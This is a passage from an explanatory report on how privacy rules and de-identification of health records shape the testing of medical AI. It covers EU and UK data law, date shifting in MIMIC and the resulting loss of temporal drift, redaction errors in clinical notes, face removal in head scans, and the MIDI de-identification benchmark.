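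The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports two other parts of the Council's position that could affect tests more directly, a principles-based definition of scientific research and an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. In the Commission's version, the exception was for sensitive data left in a data set despite efforts to keep them out, which would do little for a test set deliberately made up of health records. The research definition could matter more. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, asked in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of November 2026 for a definition that clearly covers reproducibility research, which would include rerunning someone else's benchmark.

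None of these changes to the GDPR is law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecasts that Parliament will adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the position, opposes a new definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

### The European Health Data Space

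The EU has already adopted a larger change for medical AI. Regulation (EU) 2025/327 creates the European Health Data Space, a common system for access to health records. European hospitals can usually refuse to share records now, but under the regulation they and other data holders will have to make them available for approved secondary uses.

The approved purposes expressly include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems, according to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*. The regulation classes this work as scientific research in health or care, and both companies and universities can apply. It bans some other uses, including setting insurance premiums, deciding on job offers and advertising.

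In outline, a developer testing a sepsis model under the new system would apply to a health data access body, a national authority that each member state must set up. The application would describe the purpose of the test, the records the developer needs and why it needs them. The developer would get anonymous data if that were enough for the test. Otherwise, it would have to explain why it needs pseudonymised records, and it would not get the key for re-identifying patients.

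The authority has three months to decide on a complete application. The hospital then has three months to supply the records, and the authority has two more to make them available. The developer can therefore wait eight months for the records, and the regulation allows extensions.

The developer runs its model in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where only the people named in the permit can use the records. It may take out only non-personal data, such as an AUROC, a table of error rates or a calibration curve (which compares predicted risks with actual outcomes). It can study the mayor's record inside the environment to see why the model missed her sepsis, but it can't take the record out. The developer must publish its results, including poor ones, within 18 months of finishing.

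The regulation also forbids users to re-identify patients, as the online guide *European Health Data Space (EHDS)* explains. Because this ban is law, it should count for more than a contractual ban when deciding whether data are anonymous.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Permits issued after a patient opts out don't cover that patient's records. Member states may override the opt-out for certain public-interest purposes under strict conditions. Opt-outs can also skew a test, depending on which patients opt out.

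The system isn't running yet. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), the regulation entered into force on 25 March 2025 and applies in stages, on 26 March of 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2035. Most rules on secondary use apply from 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genomic data, apply from 2031. The 2035 date concerns participation by countries outside the EU.

### Finland's early version

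Finland has used a similar model since its 2019 Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data. A national authority, Findata, grants permits for projects that combine records from several organisations. Researchers then use the records in a secure environment that meets national requirements.

Finland's timetable suggests how long a project may wait for records. The Act allows Findata three months to decide on a complete application, and up to three more in demanding cases. Delivery can then take up to 60 working days, or about three months. Even if every deadline is met, a project can therefore wait six months for its records, or nine in a demanding case. These legal limits exclude the time a team spends preparing its application.

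Finnish researchers have complained about waiting times and the fees for permits, data extraction and secure environments. They have also found it harder to join international studies, since foreign partners can't simply receive a copy of the Finnish records. Testing a sepsis model in five countries would involve the same difficulty, because the test has to be run where each country's data is held. But one application can cover records that researchers once had to request from several organisations, which helps anyone who needs data from more than one hospital.

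### What the AI Act asks of test data

The laws described so far limit the use of records, but Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires good data for testing high-risk AI systems. Test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the geographical and practical setting. The developer must document where the data came from, how it prepared them and what gaps they have.

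A developer who wants to sell a sepsis model in rural Portugal would struggle to satisfy Article 10 of the EU AI Act with intensive care records from Boston alone. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, not on a university that only publishes a benchmark.

Article 10 of the AI Act addresses one narrow problem without giving developers a general right to patient records. A developer can't check whether a model misses more sepsis in one ethnic group without knowing patients' ethnic origin, and Article 9 of the GDPR restricts such data. The original Article 10(5) allowed developers to use them to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, had to be inadequate. The developer had to control access, share the data with nobody else and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

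Article 4a of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that has become law, provides a new legal basis for processing health data to address bias. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the processing must be strictly necessary for that purpose. Article 4a therefore does not make it easier to build a general test set.

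According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the same regulation postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency counts as stand-alone, but most other high-risk medical AI falls under the later date because it is a medical device or part of one. Developers of such devices will therefore need representative test data nearly eight months before the European Health Data Space opens for most secondary uses.

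### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so purpose limitation, the ban on processing health data and the research exception all apply in similar form. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also defined scientific research, which the EU has not yet done. The definition covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not.

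Doctors and hospitals also owe patients a duty of confidentiality under common law. If a team in England or Wales wants to use identifiable records for research without consent, it can apply for approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The Health Research Authority decides, with advice from an independent group. This approval resembles the waiver that a US review board can grant.

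Patients in England have had a national data opt-out since 2018. It stops the use of their confidential information for research and planning, with some exceptions, such as uses the law requires. It does not affect their own care or cover data that no longer identify them. If the mayor were English and had opted out, her record would normally be missing from a test set built under section 251 but could still appear in an anonymised one.

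The National Health Service (NHS) increasingly keeps records in trusted research environments, which it also calls secure data environments. Researchers log in and analyse the data there, and staff check results before release. OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing general practice records, is stricter. Researchers write their code on dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and the researchers never see an individual patient's record.

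Keeping patient records in a secure environment does not settle whether a use of them is acceptable, as the case of Foresight showed. Foresight is an AI model that learns from patients' histories to predict what will happen to them next. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a version on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. They did so inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the records did not leave it.

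General practices had supplied some of those records for research on COVID-19. In 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted them about using the data to train such a model. They questioned whether this use fitted the purpose for which doctors had shared the records, and NHS England paused the project. The dispute was about training, but the model was confined to the same environment as the records, so suspending access would also stop researchers from testing it.

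## Removed dates and the loss of change over time

Hospitals change their treatments, their software and the codes in their records. A developer can test how well a model works after such changes by training it on older records and testing it on newer ones. This requires knowing which patients came first, but many public data sets don't include that information because their curators have replaced the real dates.

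### How date shifting works

The usual technique is date shifting, in which curators draw a random number of days for each patient and add it to every date in that patient's record. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) explain in *MIMIC-IV*, the data set's documentation, that all dates in this successor to MIMIC-III end up between 2100 and 2200. Two blood tests taken four hours apart from the same patient stay four hours apart, but two patients who both seem to arrive in 2130 may have arrived years apart.

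Suppose a man enters intensive care in 2003 and a woman in 2011. His dates are moved forward by 127 years and hers by 102, so the file lists his admission in 2130 and hers in 2113. She appears to have arrived 17 years before him, although she arrived eight years after.

A researcher who can't put patients in date order will usually split them at random, as Tan and colleagues did with MIMIC-III. With 80% of patients in the training set, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the woman is in the training set and the man is in the test set. The model then learns from 2011 care and is tested on 2003 care, which could never happen in real use. A random split also puts about 80% of the patients from every year, including the last, in the training set.

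A random split can inflate the model's score. Until 2008 the Boston hospital's intensive care software stored heart rate under the code 211, and its replacement used 220045. A developer working in 2007 would have had no records with the new code, but a random split puts thousands of them in the training data. The split would do no harm if nothing important had changed between 2003 and 2011.

### What the real years showed

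In *Rethinking clinical prediction*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018) measured how change over time affects a model's performance. They signed a limited data use agreement that gave them the year of admission for each patient in MIMIC-III. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on patients from 2001 and 2002 and tested it on later ones. Over ten years, its AUROC fell by 0.3 for predicting death in intensive care and by 0.15 for predicting a long stay.

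A larger study by the same group, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), compared logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks that read measurements in sequence (an LSTM and a GRU-D). The data covered 21,877 patients' first stays in intensive care, each at least 36 hours long. Each model predicted whether the patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would exceed three days, using basic facts such as sex and the first 24 hours of 181 laboratory results and vital signs.

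Nestor and colleagues trained the models in three ways that a hospital could have used at the time: once on records from 2001 and 2002, every year on the previous year alone, or every year on all earlier records. They also ran the usual random split for comparison. Even with yearly retraining on all earlier records, the random forest's AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in 2003, the first test year, and its AUROC for length of stay fell by 0.10. The sharpest drop came in 2008, when the hospital switched its record system from CareVue to MetaVision and the old codes disappeared.

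To fix this, they sorted the 181 measurements by hand into 68 categories based on clinical meaning. Both heart rate codes went into one category, for example, and three kinds of glucose test went into another. The random forest's largest drop then shrank to 0.06 for predicting death and 0.03 for predicting length of stay. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, did not solve the problem, and automatically grouping the codes by their written descriptions helped only some of the models.

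The table gives the AUROCs for predicting death. "Later years" is the average over test years from 2003 onward, with retraining on all earlier records.

| Model | Original codes: random split | Original codes: later years | Largest drop | Grouped codes: random split | Grouped codes: later years | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
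| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The random split gave the higher score in every row, with either set of codes. With the original codes, the averages differ by only 0.02 to 0.07, much less than the largest drops, because the later years being averaged include several from before the 2008 change. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data rather than from change over time, since a model tested on 2003 had only two years of patients to learn from. But with grouped codes, the scores stayed steady as the training data grew tenfold, so the amount of data probably explains only a small part of the difference.

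The 0.29 mostly reflects a change in the codes used in the records. In the 2018 paper, a random forest with grouped codes, trained on about 2,000 patients from 2001 and 2002, still predicted deaths in 2012 with an AUROC of 0.744, so the signs that a patient was dying had not changed that much. A hospital would also know when it had replaced its record system, and could remap the codes before using the model again.

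Date shifting did not completely hide the 2008 switch from CareVue to MetaVision. Nestor and colleagues point out in a footnote that anyone can tell the two systems' records apart by their codes, and an earlier team had used those codes to test models across the switch. But outsiders couldn't see the slower change before and after 2008.

### What MIMIC-IV reveals

MIMIC-IV restores part of the timeline. For each patient, it gives one shifted year, called the anchor year, and the three-year period in which that year actually fell: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 or 2020–2022. If a patient's anchor year is 2158 and the period is 2011–2013, an admission dated 2158 took place between 2011 and 2013.

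Researchers still can't put patients within a period in order by date. They can't tell whether someone in the last group arrived before the COVID-19 pandemic or two years into it. Return admissions are harder to date because each patient has only one anchor. If the anchor period is 2014–2016, an admission two years after the anchor year happened some time between 2016 and 2018. De-identification also removes the record of any death that occurred more than a year after the last discharge, so researchers can't use the data to test predictions of five-year survival.

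### A sepsis model over a decade

The three-year periods were enough for Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) to test sepsis models over time. Their paper, *AI Gone Astray*, is the technical companion to an investigation by the health news site STAT. Commercial sepsis models are secret, so they built replicas from the published lists of inputs. One used more than 40 inputs of the kinds that go into Epic's model, including diagnoses and medication orders. The other, based on a model from the company Dascena, used only age and six vital signs. They trained both on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on each period up to 2017–2019.

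These are the AUROCs for the neural network versions:

| Inputs | Random split, all years | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic-style | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic-style without diagnosis codes | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena-style | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

The Epic-style replica ended up barely better than chance, again mainly because of a change of codes. In October 2015 the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which it uses to record diagnoses, and the model had learned only the old codes.

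Including diagnosis codes raised the model's AUROC from 0.783 to 0.787 on the random split but lowered it by about 0.15 on the 2017–2019 data. A developer with only the random split would have had no reason to leave the codes out.

Medical practice changed too. Staff took fewer microbiology samples early in a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after arrival. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order these samples, so the correct answers had also shifted.

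Yang and colleagues tested replicas of Epic's and Dascena's products and did not retrain the replicas as a hospital might, so these results don't show how the products themselves performed.

### Testing over time as a routine

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) turned this kind of test into a general procedure called EMDOT. The researcher picks a simulated launch date, trains a model only on data up to that date, using either the whole history or a recent window, and then scores it on every later period. The researcher repeats this for each possible launch date.

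Zhou and colleagues applied it to six sources, including US cancer registries, COVID-19 cases, liver transplant candidates and MIMIC-IV. Scores from the random split were usually higher than those of any model a hospital could have launched by that date. The random split could also rank models in the wrong order. For five-year survival in lung cancer, a neural network beat logistic regression on the random split, 0.898 to 0.894, but did worse once the models were about four years old.

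When Zhou and colleagues tested models that predict death in intensive care, MIMIC-IV looked stable over time. This doesn't contradict the sepsis result, since the task and the inputs were different. Zhou and colleagues also had to guess each patient's year from a three-year range, which they say may have smoothed out real changes.

A steady AUROC can also hide a problem, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking stayed steady while the predicted risks drifted away from the real ones. If a model predicts a 20% risk for patients whose true risk has fallen to 10%, it may still rank patients perfectly, but an alarm set at 15% will go off for these patients even though their true risk is below the threshold.

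### Language models and hidden dates

Language models don't depend on a fixed list of codes, so a new code for heart rate should affect them less, but they still become outdated. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that general language models predict text best when it was written close to their training year, and that they do worse on text from after that year than on text from before it.

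The clearest evidence in medicine concerns guidelines. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where a newer guideline had replaced an older one. GPT-5, since superseded, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time. On questions about what older guidelines had said, the models tested were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on questions about current ones.

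The missing date is therefore a problem of construct validity for a test built from old records. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions, 250 from each of four periods. In one task, part of the prescription list is hidden and the model has to fill it in, with the doctors' actual prescriptions as the right answer. A model could lose a point for suggesting today's preferred drug for a patient from 2009. Given only a shifted date such as 2158, it couldn't work out which year's practice to follow. The paper samples by period to test whether models cope with changing practice, but its main results pool all four periods, so they don't show whether the older cases were harder.

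With real dates, researchers can measure how a model's performance changes over time. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers trained models on radiology reports from 2017 and scored them in 90-day windows from 2018 to 2022. Over those years, the patients' ages, the share with fractures, and the length and vocabulary of the reports changed. Under standard training, the smallest model had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows, which a single pooled score would not have shown.

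Models can change over time, as patients do. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* describes a test of GPT-4 on the same interviews in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. GPT-4's agreement with the reference answers differed significantly between the three dates. A benchmark score for a hosted model therefore needs to include the date of the test, and no privacy rule prevents this.

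### Does the law require the loss?

HIPAA lets a hospital keep dates through Expert Determination or a limited data set, and the 2018 and 2019 studies relied on such restricted access. Nestor and colleagues blame "de-identification requirements" for the missing years, but even Safe Harbor lets curators keep the year for most patients.

MIMIC keeps exact intervals, though, and combining these with true years can reveal dates. If a patient's file lists two admissions 360 days apart, both in 2009, the first must have been between 1 and 5 January. Johnson and colleagues say they provide only one anchor year per patient to minimise the accidental release of information.

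An expert could find a compromise, such as keeping true years but rounding intervals. HHS doesn't require a particular method, and it lets an expert approve several versions of a data set with different details, as long as nobody can combine them to identify patients. That condition is hard to meet for a data set as widely copied as MIMIC, because the expert has to consider every version already in circulation.

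A limited data set avoids this work by keeping the full dates, but it cannot be openly shared. Nestor and colleagues published their code, but only researchers who have obtained the same list of years can use it to reproduce their results.

The law is also not the main reason tests over time are rare. Five of the six sources that Zhou and colleagues used are publicly accessible under a data use agreement and include some information about time, down to the month for COVID-19 cases. Yet none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health took time into account in its evaluation. Safe Harbor is an obstacle to testing models on faster changes, such as a software update in June or a winter wave of infections, because it removes the month. Outside researchers need an expert's approval or a signed agreement to run those tests.

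## What else de-identification changes in notes, tables and images

De-identification also removes words from notes, detail from tables and parts of images, and each of these changes can raise or lower a test score. The test becomes harder than real use if de-identification removes evidence the system would have in the hospital, and easier if it removes cases or errors that would have lowered the score. Other changes, such as replacing one surname with another, usually don't change the task.

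### Blanks and realistic replacements in notes

To de-identify a note, curators run a detector, a program that marks names, dates, places and other identifiers in the text. They then either blank out the marked words or put realistic substitutes in their place. Take an invented note:

> Mr Graves, 58, saw Dr Patel in Dover on 4 May 2025. He has Addison's disease and takes 20 mg of hydrocortisone a day. He has been staying with his sister in Salem since 20 April.

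Correct redaction with blanks gives:

> Mr ___, 58, saw Dr ___ in ___ on ___ 2025. He has Addison's disease and takes 20 mg of hydrocortisone a day. He has been staying with his sister in ___ since ___.

The medical facts survive, but nobody can now tell whether he has been at his sister's for two weeks or two years. Realistic replacement keeps that information if it moves both dates by the same ten days:

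> Mr Lowe, 58, saw Dr Marsh in Ashford on 14 May 2025. He has Addison's disease and takes 20 mg of hydrocortisone a day. He has been staying with his sister in Milton since 30 April.

A faulty detector might take Addison for a surname and the dose for part of a date:

> Mr ___, 58, saw Dr ___ in ___ on ___ 2025. He has ___ disease and takes ___ mg of hydrocortisone a day. He has been staying with his sister in ___ since ___.

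Suppose the test asks for a dose that de-identification removed from the note. If the answer key comes from the original note, every system will fail the question and the test will be too hard. If doctors write the key from the redacted note, they will leave the question out, and the test will no longer cover doses.

*TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026), a description of Stanford's de-identification software, reports that among public data sets, MIMIC has placeholders where the identifiers were, while the i2b2 2014 collection of clinical notes has realistic replacements. MIMIC-IV's notes use the same mark for every kind of identifier, according to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026), so a missing surname and a missing date look alike.

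Replacement also has a privacy advantage, because a real name that the detector missed is hard to spot among invented ones. But the software has to give each person the same new name throughout, or a reader can't follow a patient from one note to the next. It can also give two people the same new name. When Posada and colleagues ran 20,000 distinct names through their software, 3.3% got the same replacement as another name.

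### How detectors delete clinical words

Recall is the share of identifiers that a detector finds, and precision is the share of the words it removes that were identifiers. Developers usually favour recall because missing a name breaches privacy, while wrongly deleting a word only loses information.

Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) measured that loss in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, using 204 private letters referring patients to rheumatologists and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They put fake identifiers where the real ones had been, so they knew which words a detector should remove. A detector based on ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical text, had a precision of 0.89 on MIMIC-III but only 0.20 on the letters, so four out of five words it removed from the letters were not patient identifiers. Its recall was similar, at 0.95 on MIMIC-III and 0.93 on the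 letters.

Part of the difference comes from how the two tests were set up. ClinicalBERT was trained on MIMIC-III, which gave it an advantage on that dataset. The answer key for the letters didn't count doctors' and clinics' details as identifiers, so ClinicalBERT, which removes names of every kind, was marked wrong for removing them. When Aghakasiri and colleagues counted those details as identifiers in 100 of the letters, precision rose to 0.49, meaning about half of the removals were still wrong.

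A computer scientist and a physician then checked 500 wrongly removed words for each of several tools. They marked a removal as clinically relevant if it changed the medical content, for example by deleting "stop" from "stop smoking". Physicians rated a removal as high-impact if it could affect diagnosis or treatment. The last column gives a rough estimate of the clinically relevant loss per note, calculated by multiplying the clinically relevant share by all of a tool's wrong removals.

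| Notes | Tool | Words wrongly removed | Clinically relevant, of 500 checked | High-impact, of 500 checked | Clinical words lost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Deidentify (modified) | 18,485 | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| Letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 89 | 67 | 2 |
| MIMIC-III | Deidentify | 31,381 | 444 | 387 | 14 |
| MIMIC-III | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 263 | 218 | 4 |
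| MIMIC-III | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 252 | 195 | 13 |

Llama's mistakes on the letters were the most likely to be clinical, but it made so few that it did the least damage per letter. The discharge summaries in this sample average about 1,500 words, so losing four to 14 words matters little unless a test question depends on one of them.

Aghakasiri and colleagues also checked an existing automatic measure of information loss, which uses a model to predict diagnosis codes from a note before and after de-identification and counts how many match. It can't detect a deleted dose or piece of family history if the codes stay the same. Its correlation with the human reviewers' judgments was −0.34 on the letters and 0.04 on MIMIC-III, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their own measure, which uses a language model to judge whether each short passage has lost clinical meaning, reached 0.78 and 0.40,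 though on only ten notes of each kind.

De-identification tools differ widely in how much ordinary text they remove. Burkin compared detectors on intensive care nursing notes from Boston. The least destructive, a language model combined with fixed patterns, removed 0.15% of the ordinary text and found 96.5% of the identifiers. Philter, an older rule-based tool, removed 7.8% and found only 91.5%. But results for language models vary. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) found that large language models had high recall but uncompetitive precision.

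The prompt also affects a language model's precision in de-identification. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service. The open model GPT-oss-120B had a precision of 0.198 with a basic prompt and 0.924 with a longer prompt that listed local identifiers and gave examples of what to leave alone.

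Some removals counted as errors are correct. Palacios and colleagues asked an expert to review 49 of them, and all 49 were real identifiers that the human annotators had missed, such as abbreviations of the hospital's name. In the study by Aghakasiri and colleagues, reviewers found 23 overlooked patient identifiers among Llama's 500 supposed errors on the letters. Published precision figures can therefore be somewhat too low.

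### One model on original and de-identified notes

The most direct way to measure how de-identification affects a test is to run the same model on the original and de-identified versions of the same notes. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4, since superseded, on 539 notes about pregnant women at a US hospital group. The model had to find patients with unstable housing, which doctors rarely record outside free text.

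Of the 223 notes that described current housing instability, GPT-4 found 90.6% in the original version and 81.2% in the de-identified version, so it missed about 42 notes instead of about 21. Precision rose from 0.831 to 0.862, which Ralevski and colleagues attributed to GPT-4 giving slightly different answers on each run.

The software replaced identifiers instead of blanking them, and some replacements were misleading. It changed the names of towns where patients lived into the names of medical facilities and, in one case, a jail. Date shifting made some past housing problems look current. In a third version that kept the real dates, GPT-4 found 83.4%, so most of the loss came from the other replacements. A hospital that saw only the de-identified result would underestimate how well the model works on its original notes.

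Other studies found almost no effect. Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022), in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, trained language models on redacted text and tested them on unredacted text from six data sets. Their scores were between 1.2% lower and 1.6% higher than those of models trained on the unredacted text. The tasks included finding the names of drugs and diseases and deciding whether a patient smoked. Masking every number, however, lowered the score on one data set by 5.1%, because the task included doses.

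Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues also summarise earlier work. One study found that de-identification changed 1.2% to 3% of the clinical concepts in a set of notes, and another found no significant difference in a yes-or-no classification task. *Closing the Gap* (2020) reports slightly better extraction of medical concepts after de-identification, probably because it makes the text more uniform. A test on de-identified text would then be a little easier than real use.

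These reassuring results have two limits. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues took two of their six data sets from MIMIC-III, so the "original" text in those two had already lost its identifiers. The tasks also hardly depend on what de-identification removes. A model can tell that a patient smokes without knowing his town, but it may need the town to work out where he is living. The findings therefore can't be extended to tests about social circumstances or the order of events.

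### Ages and places in tables

De-identification mostly makes values in tables coarser. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a review of research on clinical text, lists ages over 89, place names and patients' occupations among the details lost. The same Safe Harbor rules on age and place apply to tables. The review does not measure how these losses affect a test.

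Merging all patients aged 90 or over into one group hides differences in frailty, the loss of physical reserve that makes a minor illness dangerous. The group can include both a 90-year-old who walks to the shops and a 101-year-old who can't leave her bed. Suppose a table holds 80 patients aged 90 to 94 with a 10% risk of dying, and 20 patients aged 95 or over with a 30% risk. The risk for the whole group is 14%. A model that predicts 14% for every patient matches the group average but gives the oldest patients less than half their true risk. Testers can't see this error in the merged data, so the model passes the test more easily.

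De-identification can also make the test harder. A model that makes good use of exact age in the hospital receives only "90 or older" for the oldest patients in the test, so it can't use the age differences among them.

Coarse dates and locations can make a test impossible. If 40 people in one county catch Legionnaires' disease in June, a Safe Harbor table gives only the year of each case and the state or, at best, the first three digits of the ZIP code. The table no longer shows the cluster, so it can't be used to test whether a system detects local outbreaks.

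De-identification can also make it hard to test how well a model works for patients who live far from care. A model that predicts which patients will miss a follow-up appointment may do badly for those who live two hours from the hospital. A tester has to compare patients by distance to find out, but the table may put someone who lives next door to the hospital in the same area as someone far away. A limited data set keeps the ages and places that these tests need. Under Expert Determination, an expert might approve a file that gives travel time in bands and leaves out the town.

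### Faces in head scans

An MRI or CT scan of the head includes the skin, so software can use the scan to build a three-dimensional picture of the patient's face. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, face recognition succeeded on 97% to 98% of MRI scans and 78% of CT scans. After a program called mri_reface replaced each face with an average one, the rates fell to 8% and 5%.

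Safe Harbor's ban on full-face photographs and comparable images doesn't mention scans, so archives have had to set their own policies. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a large public collection, either removes faces from scans or restricts access to the scans (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Balancing privacy and performance*).

Removing the face from a head scan can disrupt software that measures the brain. *Facing privacy in neuroimaging* (de Sitter, Visser and colleagues, 2019) tested three removal methods on scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, patients with brain tumours, and older people with and without Alzheimer's disease. A program that measures multiple sclerosis lesions processed all 70 complete scans but failed on 13 of them after one method had removed the face. A tumour program gave a median volume of 34.8 millilitres on complete scans and 29.2 millilitres on the same patients'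 scans after QuickShear, which cuts off everything in front of a flat plane.

Dropping scans that the de-identification software can't process can also bias a test. If those scans come from patients with unusual anatomy or large tumours, the remaining cases may be easier than the ones a hospital sees.

Newer de-identification methods do less damage to scans. Wang and colleagues compared three methods on 600 head scans, using AI systems that outline parts of the brain, interpret tumour scans and write CT reports. QuickShear reduced the overlap between the software's outlines and an expert's by up to 9%, and 14% to 19% of the scans it processed failed quality control. No scans processed with mri_reface failed, and accuracy on all three tasks stayed within 3% to 5% of its level on the original scans.

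The effect of face removal depends on how close the organ is to the face. Ammar, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms on deep learning segmentation software*, used commercial radiotherapy software to outline organs on 50 head and neck CT scans before and after face removal. They measured the overlap between the two sets of outlines, with 1 meaning identical. For the mouth, the median overlap was 0.79 after mri_reface and 0.91 after a commercial tool. For deeper structures such as the brainstem and spinal cord, it was typically above 0.9. Ammar and colleagues had no expert outlines for comparison, so these results show how much the outlines changed but not whether they became less accurate.

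Altering the face in a head scan can have a negligible effect on the brain image. *A generalisable head MRI defacing pipeline* (2025) reports an average overlap of 0.9975 between brain outlines from original and altered scans, and only two failures in 2,566 scans. *De-Identification Technique with Facial Deformation in Head CT Images* describes a method that distorts the face instead of deleting it, and reports that software for outlining the inside of the skull gave statistically equivalent results on original and altered scans. But *DefaceQA*, a study of four removal tools, found that all of them occasionally made small changes to brightness across nearly the whole scan, so a tester can't assume that a region far from the face is untouched.

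Some tests cannot be run on scans with the face removed. According to the workshop summary, removing the face would also remove the disease in many cancer data sets. Testing a model that outlines tumours of the nose or mouth therefore requires scans with the face intact, and access to those scans has to be restricted.

### Text and scanner details

Hospitals store most medical images as DICOM files. Each file contains the picture and a header, a long list of fields that can include the patient's name, the date, the hospital and the machine. Some pictures also have text burned into them, such as a name in the corner of an ultrasound image. Curators have to cover this text, and a carelessly placed box can also hide a measurement or the marker for the patient's left side. Hiding the marker makes a test harder if the AI system would have it in real use. But if the system has learned to rely on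 burned-in text instead of anatomy, covering it makes the test fairer.

Missing header fields can also hide a more serious fault, which is that a model may have learned to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 emergency patients on machine A, 80 of whom have pneumonia, and 100 outpatients on machine B, 10 of whom do. A model that gives every patient on A the same high risk and every patient on B the same low risk has an AUROC of 0.85 overall. Calculated for each machine separately, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

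The tester can make that calculation only if the file shows which machine took each picture. If that field is deleted, the model can still use the shortcut, because machines can leave recognisable traces in the picture itself. The test is still too easy, but the tester can no longer tell.

Safe Harbor requires curators to remove an imaging machine's device identifiers and serial numbers, but not its manufacturer's name. Even so, the name is often missing. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (Rutherford, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) lists the manufacturers for a selection of studies from The Cancer Imaging Archive, and the entry is blank for 28 of the 59 digital X-ray studies. Some of these names may already have been missing before de-identification.

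### How MIDI tests image de-identification

Rutherford and colleagues' paper is mainly about MIDI, a benchmark for de-identification software. They took 53,581 already de-identified images of 538 patients and planted fake names, addresses, dates and other identifiers in the headers, free-text fields and pictures. A developer runs a tool on the images, and a script scores the output against an answer key that lists the change each file needs. Since the identifiers are invented, anyone can download the whole benchmark and see where a tool went wrong.

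The script checks that identifiers are gone and that patient numbers still match across files. It can also reveal missing fields, but it doesn't check whether shifted dates remain consistent between related images, so a tool could pass while putting a patient's scans in the wrong order. The key also contains judgment calls, especially about manufacturer-defined fields, where another curator might reasonably decide differently. Because Rutherford and colleagues wrote by hand the rules for planting identifiers, rare machines and unusual fields may be underrepresented.

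MIDI does not measure how de-identification affects a diagnostic model. It also doesn't appear to test face removal, because the head is not among the body parts it lists. A tool with a perfect MIDI score could still change the result of a medical AI test, and a developer would have to run the medical model on both the original and de-identified images to find out.

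## Patients and hospitals missing from the test set

A patient's record can be missing from a test set because the hospital never released any data, because the patient refused permission or was never asked, or because a rule bars the release of records of that kind. Testers can correct the score for some of these gaps, but for others they can only work out how wrong it might be.

### Hospitals that never release data

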